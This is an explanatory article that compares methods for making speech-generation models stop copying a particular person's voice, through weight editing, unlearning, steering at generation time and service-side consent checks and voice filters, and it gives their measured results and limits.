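The removed speakers' similarity score was 0.179, comfortably below the pass mark, but their word error rate rose to 47.2 percent. Kim and colleagues think the model had learned to produce noise for these speakers. Much of the speech was clearly ruined, but not every output can have been noise, since the speech recogniser still got about half the words right. Carbonneau and colleagues showed that noise by itself lowers similarity, so part of the drop may not reflect a change of voice. spk-ZRF correctly ranked this model as the worst of the group, at 0.810.

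The method failed because its formula rewards any difference from the original model's output, which is a particular sentence in the removed speaker's voice. Saying the same sentence in someone else's voice counts as a difference, but so does saying the wrong words or producing static. The part of the formula that protects retained speakers was too weak to prevent the damage from spreading to them, and their similarity fell to 0.408.

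Among retained speakers, voice copying worsened most for those who sounded like a removed speaker. Kim and colleagues separately tested clips from retained speakers whose similarity to a removed speaker was above 0.40. The original model copied these clips with a similarity of 0.637. This fell to 0.393 after gradient reversal and 0.316 after divergence maximisation, both lower than for retained speakers in general.

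Both methods penalise the original output without specifying a replacement. The training needs examples of the right words in a different voice to keep the speech intelligible, and teacher-guided unlearning provides them.

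## How can a model's weights be edited so that it stops reproducing one voice?

Three groups have tried to remove a voice by retraining the model to produce a replacement. Kong and Chaudhuri retrained the layers that process the voice input, Kim and colleagues retrained a whole speech model, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues retrained one of several modules. Their results range from almost complete removal to a modest drop in similarity to the original voice, and the most successful method did much worse when another team rebuilt it on a different model.

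### Overwriting a voice chosen by label

Kong and Chaudhuri believed in 2023 that theirs was the first method able to redact a voice from a trained speech model. It edits the conditioning network, the part of a generator that turns the user's choice of voice into numbers that steer everything else. Call the choice c, whether it is a label or a recording, and call the resulting numbers H(c). For each redacted voice the developer picks a reference voice, ĉ, and looks for a new conditioning network H′ that satisfies

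H′(c) = H(ĉ) if c is a redacted voice

H′(c) = H(c) for every other voice

The rest of the generator stays the same, so a request for the redacted voice produces the reference voice.

When users choose voices by label, the column-copying edit from the previous section solves the problem exactly. Suppose a model offers three speakers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and Ben asks the developer to remove his voice. The developer replaces Ben's column of the conditioning matrix M with a copy of Cleo's.

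| Row | Ana, before | Ben, before | Cleo, before | Ana, after | Ben, after | Cleo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Ben's label is the list e₂ = (0, 1, 0), and multiplying the matrix by it picks out the second column. Before the edit this gives (5, 3, 1). Afterwards it gives (1, 4, 2), the same as Cleo's label. The whole edit fits in one formula:

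M′ = M (I + (e₃ − e₂) e₂ᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. Multiplying by e₂ᵀ gives 1 for Ben's label and 0 for anyone else's, so the second term affects only Ben, subtracting his column and adding Cleo's.

Some models represent each speaker by a list of learned numbers, v, instead of a single 1 among zeros. The formula then needs a list u at right angles to every speaker's list except Ben's:

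M′ = M (I + (v₃ − v₂) uᵀ / (uᵀv₂))

A suitable u exists as long as Ben's list is not a weighted sum of the others. Kong and Chaudhuri tried the exact edit on a small network that draws handwritten digits, redirecting 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 9, 8, 7 and 6. The edited network drew a 9 when given a 0, and it drew the other six digits as before.

This edit requires no training and no recordings of Ben. It leaves Ana's and Cleo's voices unchanged, though Cleo might object to having their voice substituted for Ben's.

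### Redirecting a voice taken from a recording

A zero-shot model has no column for Ben, and recordings of him can differ in endless ways. The developer therefore has to train H′ to approximate the two conditions, by minimising

E_retained ‖H′(c) − H(c)‖ + λ E_redacted ‖H′(c) − H(ĉ)‖

E is an average over recordings. The first term preserves other voices, the second moves the redacted voice onto the reference voice, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

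Kong and Chaudhuri tested this on DiffWave, a diffusion model that turns a spectrogram into a waveform, as the vocoder does in F5-TTS. It was trained on recordings of one woman reading books aloud. Each of DiffWave's 30 layers has a small conditioning network that processes the spectrogram, and they retrained only the last part of each network. In separate experiments, they redacted the voices of four women and one man, none of whom was in the training data.

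Redacting each person's voice required pairs of spectrograms with the same words at the same moments, one in the redacted voice and one in the original woman's voice. A voice-conversion program, trained on about four to six minutes of the redacted speaker and 11 minutes of the original woman, produced the pairs by converting each of the redacted speaker's clips into the original woman's voice.

They trained a classifier to tell the redacted speaker from the original woman, then counted how often it identified the edited model's output as the redacted speaker's voice. They also measured the quality of the original woman's speech with PESQ, an automatic score that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. The unmodified model scored 3.33. The table compares a basic version of the method with one that adds a few layers to each conditioning network.

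| Redacted speaker | Still identified, basic | Quality, basic | Still identified, extra layers | Quality, extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0% | 3.14 | 3% | 3.27 |
| Woman 2 | 1% | 2.14 | 3% | 3.24 |
| Woman 3 | 4% | 2.49 | 9% | 3.24 |
| Woman 4 | 16% | 3.06 | 16% | 3.04 |
| Man | 52% | 2.85 | 35% | 3.03 |

The extra layers mostly repaired the damage to quality, but they made removal slightly less effective for three of the women. The man's voice was the hardest to remove, perhaps because it differed most from the voice that replaced it. Giving the 30 layers different weights in training lowered his figure to 29 percent, with a quality of 3.02. Another weighting raised quality to 3.23, but his figure was 40 percent.

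The experiment doesn't show that a third person could still use the model, which is a large gap. The only retained voice is the original woman's, which is also the replacement voice, so a network that converted everybody into her would pass both tests. The classifier also had only two possible outputs, and the clips it classified were under a second long.

Anyone running a system like F5-TTS on their own computer could also bypass an edited vocoder by installing a different one. The redacted voice would return because F5-TTS generates the complete spectrogram, including the voice, before the vocoder runs.

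The method also requires a conditioning network that is separate from the rest of the generator. Kong and Chaudhuri say it does not adapt easily to models that mix different kinds of input at the start. VoiceBox and F5-TTS do roughly this with noise, text and reference audio.

### Sample-guided unlearning

Kim and colleagues changed VoiceBox by training the whole network further. They also wanted to teach it a replacement voice. The ideal training example would be a recording of someone else saying the removed speaker's exact words with the same timing, but no real recordings like this exist.

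The first solution, sample-guided unlearning (SGU), avoids the problem by joining two unrelated recordings. Suppose Ben says "The train leaves at nine" and Cleo says "I forgot my umbrella". The program puts Cleo's clip after Ben's, joins the transcripts in the same order, and blanks out Cleo's audio. VoiceBox would normally fill the gap with speech in Ben's voice, but here it is trained to reproduce Cleo's recording. Each of Ben's clips is paired with a randomly chosen clip from another speaker, so the network learns to follow Ben's voice with someone else's.

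The drawback is that the gap has to cover Cleo's whole clip, so VoiceBox gets audio on only one side of it. Ordinarily, VoiceBox learns to fill gaps using the audio on both sides. Putting the gap across the join would be worse, because the two people speak at different speeds and with different rhythms, and the network would learn to produce unnatural speech.

### Teacher-guided unlearning

The second solution, teacher-guided unlearning (TGU), uses the original model to generate examples of the requested words in a voice other than the one being removed. VoiceBox can generate speech from text without reference audio. The voice then depends on the random noise that generation starts from, so it changes each time.

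One training step for a removed speaker goes as follows. The program takes a clip of that person, x_f, and its transcript, y. A frozen copy of the original model, the "teacher", receives only y and produces a spectrogram x̄ in a random voice. The model in training receives y, the clip with most or all of it hidden, and a mixture of noise x₀ and the teacher's spectrogram:

w = (1 − t) x₀ + t x̄

It then learns to predict the direction from the noise to the teacher's spectrogram. Leaving out a tiny constant, the loss is

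L_removed = ‖v(w, y, x_f; θ⁻) − (x̄ − x₀)‖²

where v is the network's prediction and θ⁻ its weights. Only the hidden part of the clip counts. This is VoiceBox's ordinary training with one substitution, since the correct answer used to be the rest of the person's own recording.

For retained speakers the training continues as before, with their real recordings as the answer. The total loss is

L = λ L_retained + (1 − λ) L_removed

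Kim and colleagues set λ to 0.2, which makes an error on a removed speaker count four times as much as an error on a retained one, but only a fifth of the training samples came from removed speakers. If the weights apply to each sample, the two groups have equal total weight, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for retained speakers and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for removed ones.

A random substitute is harder to trace back to the removed voice than a fixed one. The developer also doesn't have to choose a real person's voice, as in the example with Cleo, though a random voice may happen to resemble someone's.

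A network that produces only one output for each input might learn to produce an average of all the voices if it were trained on random targets. VoiceBox starts from different noise each time, so it can learn to turn the same clip into many different voices. Kim and colleagues plotted speaker embeddings of the edited model's output for eight removed speakers and found that the points intermingled, regardless of which speaker was in the reference audio.

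### Results on VoiceBox

The main experiment removed the same ten speakers as the retraining experiment. The first four rows of the table are automatic measures. The other rows come from the listening test, where participants rated similarity from 1 to 5 and compared quality with the original model's on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Measure | Original VoiceBox | Sample-guided | Teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
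| Speaker similarity, removed speakers | 0.708 | 0.194 | 0.169 |
| Speaker similarity, retained speakers | 0.649 | 0.523 | 0.631 |
| Word error rate, removed speakers | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Word error rate, retained speakers | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Listeners' similarity rating, removed speakers | 4.44 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| Listeners' similarity rating, retained speakers | 4.47 | 3.12 | 4.67 |
| Quality against the original, removed speakers | 0 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
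| Quality against the original, retained speakers | 0 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

Both methods bring the removed speakers' similarity scores well below the 0.32 pass mark. The teacher-guided model's output scores 0.169, slightly above the 0.09 average for a stranger's voice but within the middle half of real strangers' scores. The words also remain clear: the recogniser's error rate was 2.5 percent on real recordings of these ten people, so 2.4 percent on the generated speech is as good as could be expected.

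The methods differ mainly in how they affect retained speakers, whose voices the model should still reproduce. Sample guidance reduced the similarity between these speakers' real voices and the model's copies by about a fifth, a drop that listeners noticed. Teacher guidance reduced it by under 3 percent. Listeners rated its copies as slightly closer to the real voices than the original model's copies, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

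The listening test gives better evidence than the verifier that the voices are gone, because participants directly compared the reference audio with the output. A rating of 1.28 is close to "not similar at all". Participants were also judging the acoustics, so some of the drop may come from a change in the sound of the room. The replacement speech was slightly worse than the original, by about half a point.

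Most of the training time goes into repairing other voices. In both methods, similarity for removed speakers collapsed within the first tenth of training. Similarity for retained speakers also fell early, then recovered over the remaining steps.

With teacher guidance, removing one speaker instead of ten gave a similar result, with 0.164 for the removed speaker and 0.624 for retained ones. Sample guidance was less stable, with retained speakers at 0.586 in the first study but 0.479 in Kim and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, which also began by removing a single speaker.

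### A person outside the training data

The same approach can be used on someone whose recordings the model never had, because the training step doesn't depend on where the clip came from. Kim and colleagues tried this with a LibriTTS speaker whose voice the original VoiceBox had copied with a similarity of 0.678. Teacher guidance reduced this to 0.186 and sample guidance to 0.157, while retained speakers scored 0.630 and 0.602 respectively. The word error rate for this person was above 5 percent throughout, but it was higher on the real recordings, so the speech was probably difficult for the recogniser to transcribe.

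Lee and colleagues write that these two methods cannot handle people who are not in the training data. This experiment covers only one person, but it contradicts that claim, which is encouraging for such people.

### Side effects and settings

Kim and colleagues also repeated the ten-speaker experiment with a VoiceBox model trained on the smaller LibriTTS collection. Teacher guidance lowered similarity for the removed speakers from 0.503 to 0.184. Similarity for the retained speakers fell from 0.610 to 0.548, a larger drop than in the main experiment, but this training ran for only 10,000 steps instead of 145,000.

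The edit slightly weakened other abilities. VoiceBox can repair a recording by regenerating a stretch buried in noise. After teacher guidance, the repaired speech's similarity to the speaker fell from 0.666 to 0.641. The variety of voices the model produced without reference audio also became slightly less like the variety in real speech. Kim and colleagues attribute both losses to the unlearning.

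The strength of the removal depends on a setting that the user controls. When VoiceBox generates speech, it compares the network's prediction with and without the text and reference audio, and exaggerates the difference:

v̂ = (1 + α) v(w, x, y) − α v(w)

With the usual α of 0.7, similarity for the removed speakers is 0.169. With α at 0, it rises to 0.265, which still passes, but by a smaller margin. Copies of retained speakers also get worse at that setting, so an ordinary user would have little reason to choose it, though someone trying to recover a removed voice might.

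### Why teacher guidance did worse on F5-TTS

Lee and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' released code to rebuild both methods on F5-TTS. They removed the voices of ten people who were in Emilia, the large collection used as training data.

| Model | Similarity, removed speakers | Similarity, retained speakers | Word error rate, removed speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original F5-TTS | 0.657 | 0.678 | 3.36% |
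| Sample-guided | 0.106 | 0.290 | 3.70% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.510 | 0.549 | 4.03% |

Teacher guidance lowered similarity by 0.147 for the ten removed speakers and by 0.129 for the retained ones, so it mostly made the model worse at copying everyone. Sample guidance removed the ten voices, but it also removed most of the model's ability to copy anyone else.

The speaker verifier is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.510 and 0.169. Lee and colleagues used a different verifier from Kim and colleagues, so the two scores are not on the same scale. But Lee and colleagues' verifier gave sample guidance a score of 0.106, which shows that it can detect a missing voice. Insufficient training is also an unlikely explanation, since the teacher-guided run took 430 hours on two graphics processors.

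The way F5-TTS handles text may be a better explanation. VoiceBox receives a transcript in which every speech sound already has a fixed place in time, so the teacher's random voice says each word at the same moment as the removed speaker did, and the target for the hidden part of the clip contains exactly the missing words. F5-TTS receives plain letters padded with filler and has to infer the timing. Its random voice might speak faster at the start or pause in another place, so that the target repeats a word the network has just been given or skips one. These mismatches could weaken the training and raise the word error rate. Sample guidance uses complete real recordings and doesn't need the two voices to line up, which would explain why it still removed the ten speakers. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

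The settings could also explain these results. One method removed too little and the other far too much, which might happen if the balance between removed and retained speakers suited VoiceBox and nobody adjusted it for F5-TTS. Lee and colleagues were presenting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune teacher guidance carefully than its inventors did.

Kim and colleagues also differed in using audiobooks, where each reader has a label, rather than Emilia. If any of the ten people also appeared in Emilia under a second label, their own recordings would have been among those of the "retained" speakers and would have trained the model to keep copying their voices.

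The strong results for teacher guidance come from one group working with one architecture. The method also worked with a second training set, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one dataset, but not that it would work as well on other models.

### Retraining only the voice module

StyleTTS2 allows a narrower edit. Lertpetchpun and colleagues retrained only the diffusion model that produces the style for a new sentence. They call their approach poisoning, after attacks in which someone trains a model to fail on chosen inputs.

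Each training example starts with a retained speaker, say Cleo, whose style is the target. Half the time the program gives the diffusion model a clip of Cleo as the reference audio. The other half, it gives a clip of Ben but leaves the target unchanged. The loss is the squared distance between the style that the module produces, z, and the target style:

L_poison = ‖z − z_target‖²

The target can come from either of two models. In teacher-guided poisoning (TGP), a frozen copy of the original diffusion model generates it from Cleo's clip. In encoder-guided poisoning (EGP), StyleTTS2's style encoder produces it from her real recording. TGP takes its name and general scheme from the VoiceBox method, but the teacher in that method received no audio and generated a made-up voice, whereas every target here belongs to a real person.

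Neither version explicitly penalises a style that still resembles Ben's. The researchers therefore added a triplet loss, so called because it involves three styles: the module's output, the target, and a "negative" style taken from a removed speaker:

L_triplet = max(0, ‖z − z_target‖² − ‖z − z_negative‖² + β)

When Ben is the only removed speaker, the negative style is his. The margin β, set to 0.3, is how much closer the output must be to Cleo than to Ben, measured in squared distance. If the distance is 0.2 to Cleo and 0.4 to Ben, the loss is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.1, so training keeps pushing the output away from Ben. If the distance to Cleo stays at 0.2, the loss reaches zero and the pushing stops once the distance to Ben reaches 0.5. Training adds this loss to the first loss, with equal weight, only when the reference audio is of a removed speaker.

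The researchers tested all the variants on one speaker from the training data and one from outside it. Each cell in the table gives the number for the seen speaker first, then the unseen one. The perfect filter, included for comparison, is again hypothetical and always replaces the removed speaker's clip with someone else's. Quality is a program's prediction of how listeners would rate the speech from 1 to 5.

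| Model | Similarity, removed speaker | AUC | Word error rate, removed speaker | Quality, removed speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original StyleTTS2 | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.47 / 0.59 | 2.72% / 2.70% | 4.27 / 4.35 |
| Perfect filter | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 2.57% / 2.64% | 4.29 / 4.30 |
| TGP | 0.77 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.90 | 2.62% / 2.95% | 4.34 / 4.13 |
| TGP with triplet loss | 0.74 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 2.85% / 3.06% | 4.36 / 4.16 |
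| EGP | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.88 | 3.00% / 2.79% | 4.29 / 4.31 |
| EGP with triplet loss | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 7.86% / 9.15% | 3.38 / 2.29 |

EGP with the triplet loss has the lowest similarity and the highest AUC, but it damages the speech. For the unseen speaker, the word error rate more than triples and predicted quality falls from 4.35 to 2.29. Its similarity scores are also suspiciously far below the perfect filter's. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect that the triplet loss pushes the style vector outside the range of natural voices, giving the decoder inputs unlike any in its training. If so, some of the apparent privacy comes from speech that no longer sounds much like a person. Retained speakers were almost unaffected because the extra loss never applies to them.

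The most useful result is TGP with the triplet loss on the unseen speaker. It almost exactly matches the perfect filter, with a similarity of 0.60 and an AUC of 0.92, and the speech is still clear. On the seen speaker, the same method closed only a little over half the gap between the original model's similarity and the filter's. Its score of 0.74 is below the verifier's threshold of 0.86, but a real stranger would score 0.63. Without a listening test, it is hard to say whether a friend would still recognise the voice.

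Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that EGP is better than TGP. They argue that a teacher of the same size as its student only adds noise to the targets, and that the encoder's output is cleaner. For the seen speaker, the two methods reach the same similarity, and EGP's higher AUC comes from copying retained speakers better. For the unseen speaker, TGP removes more of the voice but somewhat lowers quality for all speakers. One seen and one unseen speaker are too few to establish which method is better.

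The same caution applies to the finding that speakers seen in training are harder to remove. It fits the idea that training encodes those voices more directly, and it also held for removing 15 people at once. But the seen and unseen speakers came from different parts of the dataset, and the single-speaker test compares only two people. On VoiceBox, teacher guidance did slightly worse on the unseen person (0.186) than on the seen one (0.164).

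### What each method changes, needs and costs

The costs below come from different computers and different models, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | What it retrains | Replacement voice | Audio of each removed speaker | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction of DiffWave | The last part of 30 small conditioning networks | One fixed reference voice | 4 to 6 minutes | Under 4 hours on one consumer graphics card |
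| Sample-guided unlearning | The whole model | A random real speaker | About 15 minutes | 48 hours on two A6000 processors, for ten speakers on F5-TTS |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | The whole model | A random synthetic voice | About 15 minutes | 29 hours on two A100 processors, for one speaker on VoiceBox; 430 hours on two A6000s, for ten on F5-TTS |
| TGP and EGP | The diffusion module of StyleTTS2 | A random real speaker | Nine tenths of the person's recordings in the dataset | 60,000 training steps |

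Teacher guidance took about nine times as long as sample guidance on the same processors. Much of the difference is probably because the teacher has to generate a complete spectrogram for every example of a removed speaker. In VoiceBox, this requires running the network 32 times before the training step. Even so, removing one speaker took 10,000 steps, a fiftieth as many as VoiceBox's original training.

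Retraining a small part takes less compute and risks damaging less of the model, but it leaves the other parts unchanged. In the edited StyleTTS2, the style encoder can still summarise Ben's voice and the decoder can still generate speech in it. A user with the weights could presumably send the encoder's output straight to the decoder and skip the edited module. This bypass isn't possible in VoiceBox, because the same network handles both the voice and the words.

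All the zero-shot edits also used recordings of many retained speakers to preserve the model's ability to copy other people's voices. The original developer has these recordings, but a company that downloaded the model might have to find a substitute.

The voice actor could easily supply 15 minutes of audio. The woman with the eight-second voicemail would have to make new recordings in her ordinary speaking voice, preferably on more than one device, because a model trained only on clean studio speech might not recognise her on a phone. None of these experiments tested how little audio is enough.

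## Can a service block a voice without changing the model's weights?

A company that runs a voice-cloning service can refuse to copy someone's voice without changing the model. Several companies already do this by keeping lists of prohibited voices or asking for proof that the speaker agrees. Lee and colleagues have also tried to weaken a voice inside the model while it generates speech.

### Lists of prohibited voices

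ElevenLabs, whose software produced the Biden robocall, now blocks the voices of hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities. It calls them "No-Go" voices in *An update on our preparation for elections*. The company also blocks other "high risk" voices, according to its *Safety* page, where it concedes that its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate users and miss malicious ones.

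Carpenter would probably fail if he tried to clone Biden's voice with ElevenLabs today. But a list like this covers only people the company expects fraudsters to imitate. It is unlikely to include the finance chief of an engineering firm or the woman with the eight-second voicemail.

### Proof that the speaker agrees

A consent check requires the customer to show that the speaker agreed to the clone. OpenAI asks for a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate and a second recording in which the speaker reads a fixed sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". The service rejects the request if the wording differs or the two voices don't match. Google Cloud's Chirp 3 uses almost the same sentence. Microsoft has speakers give their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, which makes it harder for a different company to reuse the recording.

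ElevenLabs has a stricter rule for Professional Voice Cloning, which trains a model further on 30 minutes to three hours of someone's speech. Customers may clone only themselves, even if another person consents, according to ElevenLabs' *Voice Cloning* help page. To verify their identity, they speak into a microphone, and the recording should sound like the audio they uploaded. Anyone who fails every attempt can try again after 24 hours, according to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*. But a fraudster would probably choose the company's Instant Voice Cloning, which needs only a minute or two of audio. ElevenLabs' safety page mentions verification only for the professional version.

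The documentation for xAI's *Custom Voices* doesn't mention a consent recording or a comparison of voices, although the website where customers create clones may require more. Customers upload a clip of up to two minutes and can use the new voice immediately. xAI offers the feature everywhere in the United States except Illinois. It doesn't say why, but the state's biometric privacy law is an obvious possible reason.

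Consent checks suit the woman with the voicemail much better than a list does. A stranger who uploads her message would also need a recording of her reading the consent sentence. She doesn't have to know that the service exists, send it a sample of her voice, or repeat the request when a new model comes out.

A fraudster could defeat this consent check by copying her voice with a downloaded model, generating the consent recording and uploading it. Good clones score about as high as real recordings on speaker verifiers, so a simple comparison would probably accept the fake. But the fraudster would already have a working clone by then, and would gain only whatever extra quality the service offers.

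OpenAI also lets all its API customers (those who use its models through their own software) create a voice from a written description, without a consent recording. Customers are not allowed to request an imitation of a named person in the description. They could still describe somebody's accent, pitch and hoarseness without naming them, but this would normally give a much rougher likeness than a recording.

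### Identity checks and restricted access

Some services also collect identifying information from customers. ElevenLabs requires contact and payment details from anyone who uses its cloning tools, and uses those details to block accounts linked to fraud. This doesn't prevent a first offence by someone with a clean record or a stolen card, but it gives investigators an initial lead.

A company can also withhold voice cloning from most of the public. When OpenAI first sold access to its Voice Engine model in November 2023, customers could choose only from six preset voices made with professional actors, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. OpenAI still allows only eligible customers to clone voices from recordings. Microsoft limits API access to eligible customers with approved uses, and Google Cloud requires customers to request access. These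 restrictions protect everyone equally, listed or not, but they also exclude individuals with good reasons to clone a voice.

### What outside testers found

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) examined how well cloning tools could imitate politicians. According to NPR's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024), the center's researchers found that every clip they heard from two of the tools, Speechify and PlayHT, was plausible.

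Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, tried six cloning services the following year, using public recordings of one of its employees. Brookman (2025) described the results to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. The researchers easily cloned the employee's voice with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked customers to tick a box or similarly declare that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made it harder by requiring a specific spoken phrase. Four of the six services, including Descript, required only a name, an email address or both to open an account.

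ElevenLabs pointed to its customer screening, its list of prohibited voices and a "voice CAPTCHA", according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. The list was irrelevant to this test because the employee was not famous. Consumer Reports recommended a list of public figures as well as consent checks. It also wanted services to refuse text containing common scam phrases, which would hinder a fraudster whichever voice they chose.

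A newer test covers Speechify alone. Law students at UCLA prepared the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July and addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. They reported that Speechify Studio, the company's voice-over product, told users to read a script aloud but accepted any speech, including a recording played into the microphone. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file, then entering a name and ticking a box. The students cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire robocall, more than two years after the original call. Speechify Studio also read out their sample message in which a grandchild begs for bail money.

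The complaint is an advocacy group's case against a company, but anyone could have repeated its simple tests. Speechify has since tightened its API, which until September 2026 let a programmer clone a voice by supplying the speaker's name and email address. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the speaker must now read a newly issued phrase, and the service checks both the words and the voice. The phrase works only once and expires quickly, so an old recording won't work. Speechify called cloning without such a check "a safety liability" but left existing clones untouched. The guide doesn't mention Speechify Studio, where the students found the problem.

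### Matching a clip against a list

To enforce a list, a service has to recognise the people on it. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a simple filter with StyleTTS2. When a user supplies reference audio, the program computes its speaker embedding, a, and compares this with the embedding b_i of every recording it holds of the removed speakers. It treats the user's clip as a removed speaker's if

max_i similarity(a, b_i) > 0.86

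where 0.86 is the verifier's default threshold. The program then picks random clips of retained speakers until it finds one that scores below 0.86 and gives that clip to StyleTTS2 instead.

The table gives average similarity to the reference audio and compares the filter's AUC with that of the hypothetical perfect filter. An AUC of 0.5 means no difference between retained and removed speakers.

| Removed speakers | Retained, no filter | Retained, real filter | Removed, real filter | AUC, real filter | AUC, perfect filter |
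|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, seen in training | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 15, seen | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 100, seen | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 1, unseen | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 15, unseen | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

A stranger's voice scores about 0.63 on this verifier, so the real filter replaced almost everyone's voice, even when the list contained only one person. Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that the filter provides little privacy benefit. It did block the removed speakers' voices as thoroughly as the perfect filter, but it also made the service useless for cloning anyone else.

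The rule probably explains much of this, because a clip has to resemble only one of the removed speaker's recordings. If that speaker has a hundred recordings, a clip of anyone else has a hundred chances of a false match. The threshold was also too low for this collection of voices. With 15 people on the list, the unmodified model's copy of one person's voice scored 0.91 on average against the most similar of the other 14. A higher threshold or a single averaged embedding for each person might have worked much better, but the researchers report results only for the default setting.

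### False alarms and misses

If the scores overlap, no threshold can block every clip of the removed speaker without also blocking clips of other people. For example, a filter might score five clips of the removed speaker at 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78, the last two recorded over a bad phone line, and five clips of other people at 0.91, 0.87, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.62.

| Threshold | Removed speaker's clips blocked | Removed speaker's clips missed | Other people's clips blocked |
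|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.86 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.93 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.93 avoids wrongly blocking any customers but lets through four of the five attempts to copy the removed speaker's voice.

In a real service, false alarms would be a bigger problem than they appear in the table, because hardly any uploads would contain a removed speaker's voice. Suppose 10 of 10,000 uploads do, and the filter catches nine of them while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. It would block about 109 clips, about 100 of them by mistake.

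The errors also increase as the list grows. If a customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being mistaken for each listed person, a list of 500 people will block about 5 percent of customers, assuming the chances are independent. A consent check avoids this problem because it compares the customer's sample with only one other recording.

The two measures could work together. A customer whom the filter mistook for a celebrity could read a new phrase into a microphone to show that the voice is their own. The company could then set a low threshold for a match and catch more impersonators without permanently excluding people who sound like someone on the list. A fraudster with a good clone could still pass the second check, so a company might want a human to review requests for the most sensitive voices.

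### Steering the model away from a voice

TruS, a method by Lee and colleagues, lets F5-TTS use the removed speaker's clip but interferes with the voice while the model generates speech. It needs one recording of the person and no training.

F5-TTS runs every layer of its neural network at each step of generation. Each layer produces an activation, a list of numbers that it passes to the next layer. TruS works on the output of each layer's feed-forward network, because earlier research had found strong traces of the speaker's identity there.

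Before the service opens, the developer runs F5-TTS with clips from N retained speakers, one clip each, and averages their activations. For layer ℓ and step t, this average voice is

P(ℓ, t) = (1/N) Σ_n X_n(ℓ, t)

where X_n is the activation for speaker n. Lee and colleagues used 30 speakers. When a request arrives with a removed speaker's clip, the program takes the activation X for that speaker at the same layer and step, and calculates how it differs from the average:

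S(ℓ, t) = (X(ℓ, t) − P(ℓ, t)) / ‖X(ℓ, t) − P(ℓ, t)‖

This is the steering vector. Dividing by the length leaves only a direction, which should represent what is distinctive about the person's voice.

Changing every layer could damage the words, so TruS looks for the layers where the speaker differs most from the average voice. It computes the cosine similarity c(ℓ, t) between X and P, then averages this over all the steps to get one number per layer, c̄(ℓ). From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these numbers across the layers, it sets a threshold:

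τ = μ + kσ

The program changes only layers with c̄(ℓ) below τ. Lee and colleagues set k to 1, which selects most of the layers. Within each selected layer, the program acts only at steps where c(ℓ, t) is below that layer's average. The selected layers and steps depend on the speaker.

At the chosen points, the program subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the steering vector:

X′ = X − α (X · S) S

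The strength, α, is 1.2. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The average voice gives (1, 2) and the removed speaker gives (4, 2). They differ only in the first number, so S is (1, 0) and X · S is 4. The program subtracts 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 from the first number, which leaves (−0.8, 2). The second number, which might carry information about the words or the emotion, is unchanged.

In this example the first number goes well past the average speaker's value of 1. The formula removes the whole component along S, including the part that the average voice shares, and a strength above 1 reverses that component. TruS therefore pushes the voice away from the speaker without aiming at any particular replacement.

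### Results on F5-TTS

Lee and colleagues tested ten speakers from the training data, ten from outside it, and ten more outside speakers from CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech by actors. They did not report word error rates for the CREMA-D speakers.

| Speakers | Similarity, original | Similarity, TruS | Word error rate, original | Word error rate, TruS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36% | 3.25% |
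| Unseen | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03% | 3.26% |
| Unseen, emotional speech | 0.217 | 0.131 | – | – |

Similarity fell by 0.180 for both the seen and the unseen speakers in the first two rows, so the method seems to work equally well for people outside the training data. The unseen speakers' word error rate rose by more than half, but the recogniser could still transcribe their speech easily.

For the actors, the researchers also used a model that compares the emotion in two recordings. The similarity score fell only from 0.732 to 0.723, so TruS appears to preserve the speaker's emotion. However, F5-TTS was already copying these voices poorly according to the verifier, so the test doesn't show whether emotion would survive a large change to a voice the model had copied well.

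The choice of layers made a modest difference. For seen speakers, changing every layer reduced similarity slightly further, to 0.462, but raised the word error rate to 3.71 percent. Changing only the layers furthest from the average, those below μ − σ, left similarity at 0.567. For unseen speakers, changing every layer gave almost the same similarity as the selective version and made the words slightly clearer, so selecting layers may not be worth the effort.

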